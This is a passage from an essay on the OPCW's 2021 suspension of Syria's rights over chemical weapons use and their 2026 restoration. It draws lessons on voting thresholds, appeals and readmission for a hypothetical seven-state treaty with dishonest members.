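In April 2020, OPCW investigators reported on three attacks in March 2017 on the town of Ltamenah. They found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian military aircraft had dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on a hospital on 25 March. According to the OPCW decision *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the attacks affected at least 106 people. The decision also concludes that a state that used such weapons after supposedly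 giving them all up must have filed a false declaration. Evidence from the attack sites thus exposed a false declaration when the paperwork alone had not settled whether it was true.

The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and its remaining weapons, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties, in which all members have a vote, suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that the OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before.

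Syria kept its membership and all its duties. According to Syria Direct, the OPCW's rules don't allow it to expel a state. It can instead restrict a member's rights, recommend collective measures by other states, or take grave cases to the United Nations, where Russia and China could veto further sanctions in the Security Council.

DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* reports 87 votes for, 15 against and 34 abstentions. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes and got 85%, because abstentions didn't count. If they had, the motion would have had the support of only 64% of the 136 countries taking part, four votes short of two-thirds.

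That way of counting would be dangerous among the seven. If the liars F and G voted to expel C, an innocent state, while one honest state voted against and three abstained, the result would be two to one. That is exactly two-thirds, so the liars would expel C without persuading any other state. A small treaty should therefore require a fixed number of votes in favour.

Syria's delegate called the reports behind the decision false and fabricated, according to TASS. Russia later complained in the Security Council that the vote broke with the OPCW's practice of deciding by consensus and damaged the organization's credibility, according to a United Nations summary. But under a consensus rule, any one of the 15 countries that voted against the suspension could have blocked it.

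#### What the suspension achieved

FDD's *OPCW Member States Hold Syria Accountable for Chemical Weapons Use* (2021), from an American advocacy institute, called the suspension, which came four years after the attacks, "appropriate, albeit overdue". Reuters (2026) describes it as largely symbolic but also a signal that the members would not accept breaches of the ban. The suspension didn't make Bashar al-Assad's government cooperate. In November 2023 the Conference went further and adopted collective measures to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria (OPCW, 2023). A later Council decision, OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), refers to more than 11 years of obstruction, including all the years Syria was suspended under Assad.

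Inspectors gained access only after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government opened sites and records to them. In May 2026 they discovered undeclared weapons, and in June Syria amended its declaration. *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026) reports that Syria added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. The OPCW had already verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared (OPCW, 2026), so its checks on the declared sites had been sound, but Syria's list was incomplete.

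In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first destroyed in Syria since 2014. The American delegate told the Security Council that the munitions due for destruction included empty M4000 bombs, the type that investigators said had carried the sarin at Ltamenah. The search continues, and Syria's state news agency reports that a team found what is believed to be more production or weapons equipment in early November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

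The Syrian case is weak evidence that suspension deters violations, since the suspended government never complied and the sites opened only after a change of government. The vote to suspend Syria may have discouraged another state from using chemical weapons, but nobody can observe that. The case is better evidence for keeping a lying member's obligations in force. Because Syria was still a member, the new government inherited the duty to declare and destroy whatever its predecessor had hidden, and inspectors could return without waiting for it to join a treaty. The other members lost little by keeping Syria's duties in force, although they also gained little for years.

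### Readmission and appeal

Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after the OPCW's Director-General reported that it had completed all the measures it had missed in 2020. The Director-General never made that report. Fadel Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* points out that 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still open on 29 June 2026. Ten days later, the Council restored all three rights by consensus.

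To make this possible, the members changed the test. In November 2025 the Conference authorised the Council to decide "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) gives a good reason for flexibility: the new government itself didn't know where all of Assad's weapons were. An honest government has no reason to work towards a condition it can't meet. But "any progress" is vague enough that a cheating member with powerful allies could exploit it.

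The seven states could avoid both problems by listing steps that a member is able to take. To get its vote back, G might have to open every site that inspectors name, hand over its purchase records and correct its chip register. The Council did something similar in practice. Abdulghany notes that on the day the Council restored Syria's rights, it also approved agreements covering two storage sites and a plan for verifying the destruction of weapons.

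An innocent member needs a quicker way back. If G's doctored images get C expelled, C will call the evidence fabricated, as Syria did, so its denial alone won't show whether it is honest. An appeal therefore needs new evidence of a different kind. C's best move is to invite inspectors into its warehouse, and the treaty should oblige the other states to send them. Until the appeal is over, the states should use only measures they can reverse, such as ignoring C's reports while continuing to collect them. If C's meters stop transmitting for a year, nobody can recover the missing readings.

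Readmission also needs a lower threshold than expulsion. Suppose both take five votes, and the states expel C by mistake. That leaves four honest voters and two liars, F and G. F and G can keep C out for good, even if inspectors clear it and all four honest states vote to readmit it. With a threshold of four, the honest states can readmit C by themselves. If G is expelled instead, F would need the votes of three of the five honest states to readmit G at that lower threshold.

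G shouldn't regain its influence on the model just because it gets its vote back. The six can leave G's old records out of training until inspectors have checked a sample of the buildings, and give its new readings little weight until they have matched independent measurements for some time. They would treat a newcomer with no track record the same way, so G would gain nothing by leaving and applying again.
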